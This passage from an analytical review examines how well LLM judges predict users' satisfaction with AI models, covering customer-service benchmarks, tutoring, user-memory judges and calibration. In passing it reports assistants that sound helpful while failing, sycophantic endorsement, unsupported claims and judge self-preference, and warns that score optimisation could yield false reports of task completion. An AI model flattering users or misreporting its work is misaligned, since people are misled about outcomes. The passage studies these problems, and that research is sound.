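The last row gives the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50%. By this measure, the talk-only judge predicted success no better than guessing, while the full-record judge did a fair amount better. The difference is understandable because 96.5% of the failed conversations ended normally, without an abrupt break for a reader to notice.

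The researchers conclude that access to evidence matters more than the capability of the model. That is plausible, but they changed the question along with the evidence. They instructed the talk-only judge to rate a feeling, and the full-record judge to rate whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the request. The full-record judge therefore rates task success and service quality rather than satisfaction. Asking the talk-only judge whether the task was done would show how much of the gap comes from the missing evidence.

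A judge that sees the tool calls can also get the score wrong. One of the 13 calls in the T-shirt conversation was wrong, but the full-record judge still gave the conversation 7 out of 7.

The table's results for the talk-only judge seem inconsistent. Conversations it rated as satisfying failed less often than average. The paper's counts for the two domains imply that the judge gave about 2,300 conversations a high score, and that about 53% of the rest failed, compared with 33% of those with high scores. That 20-point difference suggests the scores help predict failure, which is hard to reconcile with the judge's 49% chance of ranking a success above a failure.

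### Choosing between agents

The full-record judge's average scores put the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94 when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. With three other models as the judge, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.94. When two agents' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, Opus 4.8 ranked the worse agent higher less than 1% of the time.

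The talk-only judge also tracked success surprisingly well. In the published averages for the 25 agents, its satisfaction scores had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with success, and it rated the less successful agent higher in only about 10% of the pairs with clearly different success rates. Weak agents evidently sounded worse too. The researchers' claim that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about success is therefore too strong, at least for averages over many conversations.

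But some agents sounded much better than they performed. The talk-only judge gave one configuration of Qwen3-32B a 5.60 and one of GPT-5.4 a 5.56, although the first succeeded at 37% of its tasks and the second at 77%.

Companies rarely have to choose between agents that far apart. They are more likely to compare two versions of the same agent, and the full-record judge was much less reliable when agents performed similarly. When success rates differed by less than ten points, Opus 4.8 picked the worse agent in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 95% interval is wide, from about 12% to 50%, because the agents came from only 13 base models.

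Some of those 27 choices may have been right. For most of the agents, the measured success rate had a standard error of three or four points, so a gap of less than ten points could be due to chance. Bodhwani and colleagues reply that noise in the success rates should have made all the judges err on the same pairs, but that of the 60 pairs misjudged by at least one of five scoring methods, only 4 were misjudged by all five. That doesn't fit well with their statement elsewhere that averaging four judges didn't reduce the error because the judges made the same mistakes. Letting the judge decline to rank pairs whose scores were too close did help. It was then wrong on 14.8% of the close pairs it ranked, but it ranked fewer than half of them.

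The choice of judge can also affect which agents score well. Compared with GPT-5.5 as a judge, Opus 4.8 favoured agents built on Claude, its own model family, by 0.75 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers interpret this as self-preference, but comparing two judges can't show which of them is biased, and both ranked GPT agents higher than their success rates justified.

### Whose satisfaction was it?

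The customers in τ²-bench were language models following a script. Each had a task and a persona, such as an impatient customer or a sceptical one who haggles over fees. There were no real customers whose satisfaction could be measured, so the "satisfaction" in the headline result describes how the service looked to the three people on the panel.

The panel was also told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and reminded that an agent can feel great to deal with without solving the problem. Raters who followed these instructions would have ignored the outcome even when they could see it. A real T-shirt customer would care about the outcome, and might check his orders that evening or find the wrong shirt in the parcel a week later. The study shows that impressions at the end of a chat do not always reflect a failure, though a customer's lasting opinion might.

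Success in the benchmark may also differ from what the customer wants. If an airline's rules forbid a refund, an agent that politely refuses passes the task but may annoy the customer, while an agent that grants the refund fails the task but makes the customer happy. The more such cases a test contains, the weaker the link between satisfaction and success will be, even if every rating is accurate.

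The sample also matters. The panel's transcripts seem to have come from a separate set of 12 configurations of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had deliberately crippled four of these, for example by limiting the number of steps the model could take. The panel gave three of the crippled configurations average scores between 2.7 and 3.1, lower than any of the eight intact ones, so it did notice something wrong with most of them.

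The fourth could take only six steps, so it never finished a task, yet outside raters gave it an average of 4.64, almost the highest of all 12. Each of its replies looked helpful up to the point where the conversation was cut short. The ratings missed this failure, but a company could detect it for free by checking whether conversations finish.

If the panel gave most of the broken agents low ratings and satisfaction still had no positive correlation with success overall, then among the working configurations, failed conversations probably got higher ratings than successful ones. Correct refusals or differences between customer personas could produce that pattern. The talk-only judge's average score ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 across personas, and it differed by 1.2 points between anxious and sceptical customers even though the agents succeeded equally often with both.

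Finally, the sample is small. Of the 40 satisfying conversations, 23 were failures, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. At the lower end, highly rated conversations would be noticeably less likely to fail than others.

### The tutoring conversations

Bodhwani and colleagues repeated their analysis on conversations with real users from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected them to compare simulated users with human ones. Paid workers chose a mathematics problem, worked through it with an AI tutor, rated the tutor from 1 to 10 and submitted a final answer. The ratings came from the users themselves, so the objection about fictional customers doesn't apply.

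Workers rated the tutor at least 8 out of 10 in 31 of the 50 conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues used, but 12 of those 31 workers (38.7%) had the wrong answer. One worker gave the tutor a 10 after it congratulated them and said that "the correct total is indeed 165", although the tutor's own working implied 330 passes between the players in a game.

The researchers compare the 38.7% of highly rated conversations that ended in a wrong answer with a limit of 20%, which they consider the most a valid test should allow. The base rate would be a better comparison, but they don't report it for these 50 conversations. In the 427 tutoring conversations that Dou and colleagues analysed, about 34% of the workers ended with a wrong answer, so a highly rated conversation was about as likely to end in one as any other. With only 31 highly rated conversations, the true figure could be anywhere from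 24% to 56%, so a moderate link between ratings and success is still possible.

A wrong answer is also not always the tutor's fault, because the worker submits it and can make a mistake at the last step even after excellent help. Workers can get the right answer despite poor help, too. Those who used Phi-3 medium, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest share of correct answers among the nine tutors, at 79%, but gave it the second-lowest average rating, 5.7. Phi-3 models sometimes gave away the solution in their first reply. Dou and colleagues removed the conversations that ended there, but if the model also gave answers too quickly in the remaining ones, that would explain both numbers. Workers chose their own problems, so those who used Phi-3 medium may instead have chosen easier ones.

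The tutoring result is the best evidence in *GAUGE* that people can be pleased with help that didn't work, because the people who were pleased were the ones who needed the answer. But they needed it only for a paid task, and a student with an exam the next day might have checked the steps.

### Pleased and poorly served

Answers to mathematics problems and database queries can be checked against a correct answer. Many conversations have no such check, and in some of them the reply that pleases the user most may do them harm. For example, a user who writes that her sister ignored her birthday message out of spite may feel better if the assistant agrees, but she may also be less likely to phone her sister and find out that the message never arrived.

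Chi and colleagues studied this risk with GPT-5.6. The model replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two language-model judges scored how much each reply soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation ("reframing"), and endorsed the person's account of events or judgment of other people. Such endorsement overlaps with sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear.

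The friend and therapist personas both soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more, by 0.21 standard deviations, and reframed slightly less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more. But when 94 members of the public rated a sample of the replies for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, the friend averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73. The researchers had decided in advance to count the friend and therapist as equivalent if their ratings differed by less than half a point, and the difference was 0.09.

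The ordinary raters who were asked to look for the endorsement found only 18 of the 30 instances that both clinically trained raters had identified. A satisfaction judge that reproduced ordinary readers' opinions of these replies would also often miss the endorsement, and agreeing more closely with those readers would not help it detect more instances.

Chi and colleagues' study shows that helpfulness ratings of replies can miss a difference that clinicians would consider important. But the raters were onlookers, not the people who had written the posts. Endorsing a poster's view can also be right, since a sister described as spiteful may really be spiteful. The study didn't measure what happened to anyone afterwards, so it doesn't show that users who received the friendlier replies ended up worse off.

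The booking study contains a milder version of the same conflict. The judges predicted that users would prefer an assistant that adapted to their personality, by 60% to 35% when the assistant had only the conversation to work from. The adapting assistants also made more claims that the database didn't support. The same two judges scored truthfulness on a five-point scale, and the average fell from 4.71 to 4.61 for assistants that adapted from the conversation alone and to 4.54 for those given the trait itself. The differences are small, and the assistants that adapted from the conversation also met users' requirements slightly better. But a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have missed the drop in truthfulness.

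### Satisfaction for its own sake

One reply is that satisfaction was never supposed to measure success. A customer whose refund arrives after forty minutes of repeated questions has had a bad experience that a database check would miss. If satisfaction always matched success, a company that could check success directly would not need to estimate satisfaction. Bodhwani and colleagues accept this point, describing the two as complementary and recommending that a company test for both before it releases an agent.

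The reply is right about measurement, but it is a weaker defense once a company acts on the scores. A developer who repeatedly keeps whichever version scores higher will tend to end up with an assistant that does whatever raises the score, including falsely reporting that a task is complete and agreeing with a user's worst suspicions. This could happen even if the judge estimated satisfaction perfectly, so a satisfaction score needs a separate check on the outcome wherever possible.

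The reply also depends on the score measuring the user's satisfaction. The panel's agreement with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't establish this, nor can the agreement of 350 ratings with Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, because none of those raters was the user. Testing it requires ratings from the people who had the conversations.

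## Agreement with the users' own ratings

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared judges' satisfaction estimates with the users' own scores. They tested the judges on 6,474 replies to 90 users from their collection of Chinese planning conversations, in which participants had scored every reply from 1 to 5. For each reply, the judge read the conversation up to that reply, without the user's reaction, and predicted the user's score.

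Most of the judges in the table use Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. The exceptions are BERT, which was trained on other users' ratings, and the method that copies scores from similar replies the same user had rated. The figures in the last row are based on the assumption that dissatisfaction is as common in the test as in the whole collection.

| Judge | Information about the user | Pearson correlation | F1 for DSAT |
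|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR-style rubric | None | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Task rubric | None | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Zero-shot prompt | None | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Few-shot prompt | None | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Prometheus-style rubric | None | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| BERT | None | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Prompt with similar replies | The replies and the user's scores for them | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Copied score | The user's scores for similar replies | 0.33 | 0.24 |
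| User-memory judge | A summary of the user's ratings and conversations | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Flag every reply | None | 0 | 0.27 |

The five language-model judges without personal information did poorly. The best, which used a grading prompt in the style of the Prometheus evaluation models, accounted for only about 4% of the variation in users' scores (0.21² ≈ 0.04). Only the SPUR-style judge was better at finding dissatisfied users than a judge that flags every reply, and only slightly.

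BERT's correlation with the users' ratings was close to zero, but it had little training data. The researchers split the data by user and put 90 of the 115 participants in the test set, so BERT probably trained on data from at most 25 people.

### A memory of one user's ratings

In the user-memory judge, Qwen3-8B first summarizes how one user rates replies, then uses the summary to score that user's other conversations.

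To score replies about a trip, for example, the model builds the memory from the user's conversations about recipes, gifts and learning. Its input includes the user's score for every reply in those conversations and, for scores of 3 or lower, the reason the user picked from a short list. It also includes a profile of the user's age, occupation, personality and habits such as spending, but not the ratings for trips. Users in the test rated about 72 replies each, so a memory for one of the four tasks draws on roughly 54 ratings from the other three.

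The memory contains:

- the user's average score and how often they gave each score from 1 to 5
- what separates a 3 from a 4 for this user, which is the line between dissatisfied and satisfied
- what separates a 4 from a 5
- any requirements that are specific to this user
- the format the user prefers
- observations about particular types of task.

The model finds the two thresholds by comparing replies that received neighbouring scores. It is instructed to avoid descriptions that would fit every user and to cite actual examples for the line between 4 and 5. One user's memory might record that a plan without prices gets a 3, a plan with prices gets a 4, and only a plan that also has a timetable gets a 5.

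In the second stage, the model reads the memory, the profile, the task, the last five messages and the reply it has to score. It then follows a checklist:

1. If the reply doesn't answer the request, ignores a constraint or offers too little help, it gets a 1, 2 or 3.
2. If the reply passes the lower threshold, the model checks it against the upper one. The reply gets a 5 only if it clearly meets the user's requirements for detail and format, and otherwise a 4.
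3. The model chooses a reason for the score.

The judge's explanations are less reliable than one might expect from the checklist. A user who wanted help with an anniversary gift rated one reply 2. The judge rated it 3 and explained that the reply failed to meet preferences about travel and learning a language, which came from the user's other conversations. Wang and colleagues treat the explanations as a by-product and don't measure how often they match the users' real reasons.

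### Matching the user's scale

The judge's raw scores may be too generous for a strict user and too harsh for a lenient one. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to correct this, both using the user's scores from other tasks. They applied the correction to all the replies that one user received on one type of task, about 18 replies on average.

The simpler correction, mean-shift calibration, moves every score in the block by the same amount:

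new score = judge's score + user's past average − judge's average for the block.

It rounds the result to a whole number between 1 and 5.

The main results use a rank-based correction instead, which the researchers call CDF calibration. It sorts the block's replies by the judge's score, counting the lowest as rank 0, and calculates each reply's position:

position = (rank + 0.5) / number of replies.

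Each reply then receives the score at the same position in the user's past ratings. The table shows this for an invented block of five replies and two users. The strict user's past scores were 40% 3s, 40% 4s and 20% 5s, and the lenient user's were 20% 4s and 80% 5s.

| Reply | Judge's score | Rank | Position | New score, strict user | New score, lenient user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 |
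| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 4 | 5 |

Reply 4 is in the middle of the block, at position 0.5. The lowest 40% of the strict user's past scores were 3s and the next 40% were 4s, so that user's middle score is a 4. The lenient user's middle score is a 5.

Replies 1, 4 and 5 all got a 4 from the judge, but only reply 1 counts as dissatisfied for the strict user because the table ranks tied replies in the order they appeared. The published formula has no rule for ties, which must be common when a judge gives whole-number scores to 18 replies. Mean-shift calibration would not change any of the strict user's five scores, since that user's past average of 3.8 is close to the judge's 4.0. For the lenient user, it would give the same result as the table.

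Both corrections set a block's average score in advance. If a company improved its assistant and every reply in the block got better, the corrected scores would still average about the same as the user's old ones. To compare different assistants, Wang and colleagues use a variant that measures each new score against the judge's scores for a fixed set of replies, so a better assistant can score higher.

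They tested the parts of the method on 20 users and 1,594 replies. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then F1 for DSAT.

| Version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.14, 0.05 | not tested | not tested |
| Memory | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.34, 0.42 | 0.37, 0.40 |
| Memory and mean shift | 0.35, 0.39 | 0.38, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.40 |
| Memory and rank-based correction | 0.34, 0.41 | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.42, 0.42 |

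The memory made by far the largest difference. With the memory and the rank-based correction, replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.42 but barely changed the F1 for dissatisfied replies. None of these models is among the most capable of 2026, so a stronger judge might do better.

### Knowing the user or knowing the scale

A judge can achieve a respectable correlation without learning anything from the reply. Suppose it ignores the conversation and gives every reply the user's average score. Its correlation with the real scores is then the square root of the share of variation that lies between users:

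correlation = √(variation between users' averages / total variation).

If differences between strict and lenient users make up just 11% of the variation, this judge reaches 0.33. At 13%, it reaches 0.36, the same as the user-memory judge.

Several published results suggest that much of the gain comes from information about the user's scale. Copying the user's scores for similar replies, without assessing the new reply at all, reached a correlation of 0.33. Qwen3-8B reached only 0.14 when it was given similar rated replies in a prompt and had to reason about them. That prompt told the model not to follow the mix of high and low scores in the examples, which meant disregarding much of what they showed about the user's scale.

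The mean shift adds the same amount to every score in a block, apart from rounding and the limits at 1 and 5, so it can't help the judge tell a good reply from a bad one within that block. It still raised the correlation for Qwen3-8B from 0.30 to 0.35. The main comparison applies this correction to the user-memory judge but not to the judges without personal information.

Correlations within single users would directly test whether a judge detects more than how strictly each user rates. They are calculated by subtracting each user's average from their scores, subtracting the judge's average for that user from its predictions, and correlating what remains. A judge whose predictions reflected only each user's strictness would score zero. Wang and colleagues define such measures in an appendix but report no results for them. They also list baselines that use only the user's past average, median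 or most common score, but leave these out of their tables.

The judge's F1 for dissatisfied replies was 0.37, compared with 0.24 for copied scores. Both methods probably flag each user's replies at about that user's past rate of dissatisfaction, so the difference suggests that the judge learns something from the reply itself as well as learning the scale.

An F1 of 0.37 is still low. Because the correction copies the distribution of the user's past ratings, the judge should flag about as many replies as actually dissatisfied the user, which makes precision and recall roughly equal. For every 100 replies that dissatisfied users, it would then catch about 37 and wrongly flag about 63 others, so a company trying to find which reply had annoyed a particular user would usually get the wrong one.

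Few companies could give the judge this much information, because most users never rate a reply, let alone 54 of them. Knowing how a person uses the rating scale helps predict their scores, but a developer who wants to improve the assistant needs to know which replies to that person were bad.

Wang and colleagues then used the judge in PersTurnBench, a benchmark that compares assistants. Seven newer models wrote replies at 300 points in the old conversations, and the judge predicted how the users would have scored them. The predicted average satisfaction ranged from 4.81 for Kimi K2.6 to 4.43 for MiniMax M2.7, and the predicted share of replies that would dissatisfy users ranged from 1.3% to 13.7%. The users never saw the new replies, so the predicted ranking still needs testing. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a cheap way to screen models before a study with users.

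### Researchers and their research assistant

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* tests judges on people with specialised needs. Twenty-one computer scientists used MyScholarQA, an AI tool that searches scientific papers and writes reports. The tool infers a profile of the user's interests from papers they choose, and proposes ways to adapt a report to them before writing it. Each participant brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview and explained aloud what they liked and disliked.

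The tool did well in an earlier evaluation with simulated users and language-model judges. Real users were satisfied with 73% of the 1,044 items they rated. The researchers used these users' comments on the rest to identify nine common flaws that the automatic measures had missed.

| Output | Flaws, with their share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|
| Profile | Wrong terms for the user's field (27.6%); a claim that fits only some of the papers (17.9%); a convention of the field presented as a personal trait (12.8%); a false contrast (12.2%) |
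| Proposed adaptation | Too narrow (43.8%); too far from the question (23.6%) |
| Report | Too vague (38.0%); wrong format or style (25.3%); part of the request ignored (22.8%) |

The researchers then checked whether judges could have predicted the ratings. For each flaw, they matched every output that a user had disliked for that reason with two outputs that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one similar in style. A judge that always answers "satisfied" is therefore right 66.7% of the time, however common the flaw was in the interviews.

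Four language-model judges received the same material as the users, including the users' papers, plus a description of the flaw and six labelled examples. None did significantly better than 66.7% on any flaw, and removing the descriptions didn't help.

This is a poor result, but failing to beat the majority class doesn't mean that a judge has learned nothing. Suppose a judge flags half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones. It is right on

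(0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 2) / 3 = 66.7%

of the outputs, the same as a judge that never flags any. Yet an output that it flags is more likely than average to be one that the user disliked, and its kappa is 0.25.

The user-memory judge would probably fail this kind of test too. If its precision and recall are both 0.37 and users are dissatisfied with 16% of replies, its accuracy is about 80%, which is lower than the roughly 84% it would get by always answering "satisfied".

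The test sets were also small. The published percentages imply 18 to 43 disliked outputs for each flaw, so each test set had 54 to 129 outputs. On the smallest, a judge would need about 80% accuracy to do significantly better than guessing, even before the researchers' correction for running many tests. The study is good evidence that judges without further training can't replace these users, but it could easily have missed a small advantage over guessing.

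The judges had plenty of personal information in the form of papers, but no summary of how each person tended to rate. That may help explain why personal information seemed to help the user-memory judge so much more, since its memory drew on dozens of the user's scores.

### Other tests with users' ratings

The correlation with users' ratings can differ greatly on the same data depending on whether researchers average the ratings. In *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) collected 1,846 real uses of AI assistants from 712 people in 23 countries, a dataset they called User Reported Scenarios (URS). GPT-4 scored how well ten assistants answered the users' questions, and the benchmark's scores correlated at 0.95 with users' reported satisfaction.

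The 0.95 describes people's general experience, not their satisfaction with particular conversations. In the PersTurnBench paper, Wang and colleagues tested judges on 584 individual sessions from URS. The best judge, which used memory, had a correlation of 0.28 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.16 for a simple prompt without memory. Memory helped less with finding dissatisfied users, raising F1 from 0.52 to 0.54. The F1 scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of dissatisfied sessions. If it was 37%, flagging every session as dissatisfied would also score 0.54.

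Dou and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared GPT-4o's ratings of SimulatorArena conversations with the workers' own. The workers had used assistants for mathematics tutoring and to write 459 documents, such as emails and blog posts. The researchers sorted each task's conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty (for tutoring) or document type (for writing). The rank correlation between GPT-4o's average ratings for the groups and the workers' was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents.

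An average group has about 16 or 17 conversations, so these figures are weak evidence about a single user. Dou and colleagues also adjusted the workers' ratings to remove differences between strict and lenient raters. GPT-4o therefore didn't need information about how strictly each worker rated, whereas such information probably accounts for much of the user-memory judge's success.

In a harder version of the test, a language model played the user in a new conversation. GPT-4o rated the assistant in that conversation, and the researchers compared its rating with the real worker's. For single conversations, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the task and the simulated user's instructions. The best version reached a correlation of 0.77 over the 27 tutoring groups, but only 0.36 for single conversations.

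Matching users' ratings is difficult partly because people can have quite different experiences with the same assistant. Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of workers who had used the same assistant to write about the same topic. In 78.5% of the pairs the workers gave different ratings, and in 41.9% the ratings differed by more than one point. Personal taste may explain some of these differences, but each worker also had a separate conversation, and the assistant may have done better in one than in the other.

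Judges also do poorly when they have everything both speakers said. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a similar task without an AI assistant, estimating how successful strangers thought their conversation with each other had been. It used 1,636 recorded conversations of about half an hour, after which the participants answered a survey. The best judge that read transcripts had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the survey scores, and the best one that listened to the audio reached 0.32. These figures use the best prompt for each model, so they are probably slightly too high.

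The judges did much better on extreme cases. When Züfle and colleagues paired the 91 most successful conversations with the 35 least successful, the same two judges gave the better conversation a higher score in 90.3% and 93.6% of the pairs. In a more ordinary sample, every judge did so in fewer than 70% of the pairs. Always choosing the longer conversation would have been right in 83.2% of the extreme pairs and 61.3% of the ordinary ones.

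### Why the results on thumbs look better

SPUR's weighted F1 of 75.4 on Copilot looks far better than the 0.13 correlation between the SPUR-style judge's scores and users' scores for single replies. The comparison below also includes tests against ratings that did not come from the users.

| Test | Who gave the ratings | What the judge read | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR on Copilot | Users who chose to click | Whole conversation | Weighted F1 of 75.4 | About 58 for guessing, if 70% of the thumbs were up |
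| LLM-Rubric, live conversations | Users with assigned topics | Whole conversation | Correlation 0.35 | 0.14 for GPT-3.5 alone |
| GPT-5.1 on ChatGPT messages | Users who marked disliked replies | The user's next message | Area 25.9% | 17.8% for guessing |
| Wang and colleagues, no personal information | Users who scored every reply | Conversation up to the reply | Correlation 0.13 to 0.21 | 0 for guessing |
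| Wang and colleagues, user memory | The same users | The same text and the memory | Correlation 0.36 | 0.33 for copied scores |
| MyScholarQA | Users who reviewed each output | The output and the user's papers | Not significantly above 66.7% accuracy | 66.7% for guessing |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues | Outside readers | Two whole conversations | 59.0% agreement | 47.4% between readers |
| Customer-service agents in *GAUGE* | Panel of three outside readers | Whole conversation | Correlation 0.85 | 0.85 between people |

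SPUR did better partly because it detects satisfaction after the user has responded, while the SPUR-style judge had to predict it beforehand. Items such as Gratitude and Repetition depend on what the user writes, so a rubric built on them provides little evidence before the user responds to the reply. This can't explain the whole difference, though. In the tests on ChatGPT messages, seeing the user's reaction helped GPT-5.1 only modestly, and the judges of conversations between strangers did poorly even with the complete transcript.

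The raters also differ. If Copilot users mostly give ratings when they feel strongly, the Copilot test contains more of the clear cases that Züfle and colleagues found easy. Wang and colleagues paid users to score every reply, including the many that were merely acceptable.

SPUR used GPT-4 to estimate one label for a whole conversation, which gives the user several chances to show pleasure or annoyance. The SPUR-style judge used the much smaller Qwen3-8B to score single replies. The model checked the rubric and chose SAT or DSAT, rather than scoring each item from 1 to 10 as in SPUR. Wang and colleagues converted SAT to a score of 4 and DSAT to 3, so the judge couldn't distinguish a 1 from a 3 or a 4 from a 5, which probably lowered its correlation with users' ratings.

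The measures also exaggerate the difference. On the ratings that Wang and colleagues used, a judge with an F1 of only 0.30 for dissatisfied replies would have a weighted F1 of about 0.78 if it flagged about as many replies as there are dissatisfied ones. That is higher than SPUR's weighted F1 on Copilot, but always answering "satisfied" would score 0.77 on the same ratings.

Judges seem to agree much more closely with outside readers than with users, but the tests in the table used different conversations. The customer-service test included the deliberately crippled agents, which made differences in quality easier to see, and each of its panel scores was the average of three people's ratings.

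A single user's score can't be averaged with others to reduce noise, which limits how closely any judge can match it. If users rated the same replies twice and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.5, even a judge that knew their underlying opinions perfectly would be expected to correlate at about 0.71 (√0.5) with either set. Wang and colleagues didn't report repeat ratings, so it isn't clear how far a correlation of 0.36 is below the highest a judge could reach.

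## Whether an outsider can know what a user wanted

Judges may match users' ratings poorly because the models read badly, or because a transcript leaves out something that no reader could recover. The case for a missing ingredient is a short argument that applies to people as well as to models:

1. Whether a user is satisfied depends partly on what the user wanted.
2. The transcript does not fully state what the user wanted.
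3. The judge sees only the transcript.
4. So two users who wanted different things can produce identical transcripts, one of them satisfied and the other not. The judge gives both the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

Suppose two people have the spreadsheet conversation word for word. One has to print a parts list that afternoon and doesn't mind a five-step import she will do once. The other opens the file every morning and wanted a setting that would fix the problem permanently. Both write "ok thanks". Whether the judge labels the conversation SAT or DSAT, it will be wrong about one of them.

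The argument shows that some error is unavoidable, but not how much. That depends on how often users with the same transcript differ.

### The error that no judge can avoid

If a share p of the users who would produce a given transcript are satisfied, a judge is right about p of them when it answers SAT and 1 − p when it answers DSAT. Choosing between the labels at random gives an accuracy in between, so no judge can exceed max(p, 1 − p). For example, if 70% of the people who would have the spreadsheet conversation are satisfied, the highest possible accuracy on it is 70%.

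A judge can avoid the forced choice by giving a probability s that the user is satisfied. If a satisfied user counts as 1 and a dissatisfied one as 0, the average squared error is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

The judge affects only the last term, which is zero when s = p. The remainder, p(1 − p), is the lowest error any judge can achieve. The table shows the error for p = 0.7.

| Judge's estimate | Average squared error |
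|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

A judge that gives each of these users a 0.7 probability of being satisfied is right about the group, but it can't tell which users are the unhappy 30%. Because 0.7 isn't wrong about either spreadsheet user, step 4 of the argument applies to labels rather than probabilities.

For scores from 1 to 5, a judge's average squared error can't be lower than the variance of the scores that users with the same transcript would give. If half of them would give a 3 and half a 5, the best estimate is 4, which is one point off for every user.

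The floor on a judge's error is very low for some transcripts. If an assistant answers a question in a language the user can't read, nearly everyone would be dissatisfied, whatever exactly they wanted. If 5% of users would be satisfied (p = 0.05), a judge can be right 95% of the time by predicting dissatisfaction, and the floor for squared error is below 0.05. That floor is highest, at 0.25, when users are evenly split between satisfied and dissatisfied. The floor for a whole collection is the average of the floors for its transcripts.

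Researchers can't usually measure p, because two long conversations are almost never identical. But a judge's error gives an upper limit on the floor. If a judge's average squared error on a collection is 0.15, the floor for that collection can't be above 0.15, apart from sampling error. A lower limit is much harder to find, because a weak judge's error may be far above the floor. Poor results alone are therefore no evidence that transcripts lack the necessary information.

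Saito and colleagues noticed very similar messages with opposite labels, which is closer to what the argument predicts. But these were single messages rather than whole conversations, and a careful reader might have found a difference between them.

### What more information can do

Let Y be the user's satisfaction, T the transcript, and U some further information about the user. The law of total variance states that

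Var(Y | T) = E[Var(Y | T, U) | T] + Var(E[Y | T, U] | T).

The left side, which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no label, is the floor for a judge that has only the transcript. The first term on the right is the average floor for a judge that also has U. The last term measures how much the chance of satisfaction differs between users once U is known. A variance can't be negative, so on average the extra information lowers the floor or leaves it unchanged.

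In the spreadsheet example, suppose half the users need the file once and 90% of them are satisfied, while the other half use it daily and 50% are satisfied.

| | Share satisfied | Lowest squared error | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who need the file once | 90% | 0.09 | 90% |
| Daily users | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Average if the judge knows which is which | 70% | 0.17 | 70% |
| Judge with the transcript only | 70% | 0.21 | 70% |

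The floor falls by 0.04, the variance of 0.9 and 0.5. For daily users it rises from 0.21 to 0.25, because learning that someone uses the file every day makes the judge less sure about that person. The highest accuracy stays at 70%, since "satisfied" is still as good a guess as any for both groups. Information about users improves accuracy only if it changes the best label for some of them.

The formula describes an ideal judge that uses all its information perfectly, but a real judge can misread the extra information and do worse than it would without it.

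### What users leave unsaid

Satisfaction surely depends on what a user wanted, but the effect may be modest. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember users' preferences, has a language model play four users and rate replies as each of them. A second score applies one rubric to all four. When the assistant had selected the right setting, the two scores were equal for 72% to 87% of replies, depending on the user. The simulated user gave the lower score on 11.0% of replies for one user and 21.5% for another. The scores would probably differ more on replies that got the user's preference wrong.

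What users leave out of a request is easier to measure when there is a written record of what they wanted. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated users by giving GPT-5.6-terra the full instructions for 74 web tasks, such as booking a stay or hiring a freelancer, and having it ask for help as one of 44 invented people. An AI agent then attempted the task in a browser, with only the simulated user's messages as instructions.

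With GPT-6 Astra as the agent, the simulated users mentioned about 76% of the requirements for information-finding tasks. Forcing the agent to ask a question before acting didn't raise that figure. Li and colleagues also examined runs across nine agents that scored lower than a run with the original instructions. Among these runs, 22.9% of those with simulated older users lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned, compared with 6.2% of those with simulated experts. These figures are weak evidence of how much real people omit, because the instructions allowed the simulated users to leave things out.

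Real users may form some of their wants during the conversation. Someone who asks for a present for her father might discover, on seeing a list of gadgets, that she would rather take him somewhere. If she tells the assistant, the transcript records the want almost as soon as she forms it. Longer conversations also help, because a user who has rejected two suggestions has revealed more than her first message did. On average, extra messages can only lower the minimum error an outsider can achieve in estimating what she wanted.

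The spreadsheet user might also close the window without commenting, and the reactions users write are often ambiguous. Even if users' wants don't exist in advance, the argument's conclusion follows if the transcript omits anything that affects satisfaction, such as whether the import procedure worked when she tried it.

A developer can have the judge score only what the transcript shows. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, the judge marks a need as "not disclosed" if the user never expressed it, and as "not observable" if the evidence doesn't show whether the assistant satisfied it. Neither counts toward the satisfaction score, and the judge isn't allowed to treat praise or a decision to stop as proof of satisfaction. These scores are easier to defend, but they cover only the needs that users voiced. If the judge can't score any need in a conversation, that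 conversation gets no satisfaction score.

### Judges that know something about the user

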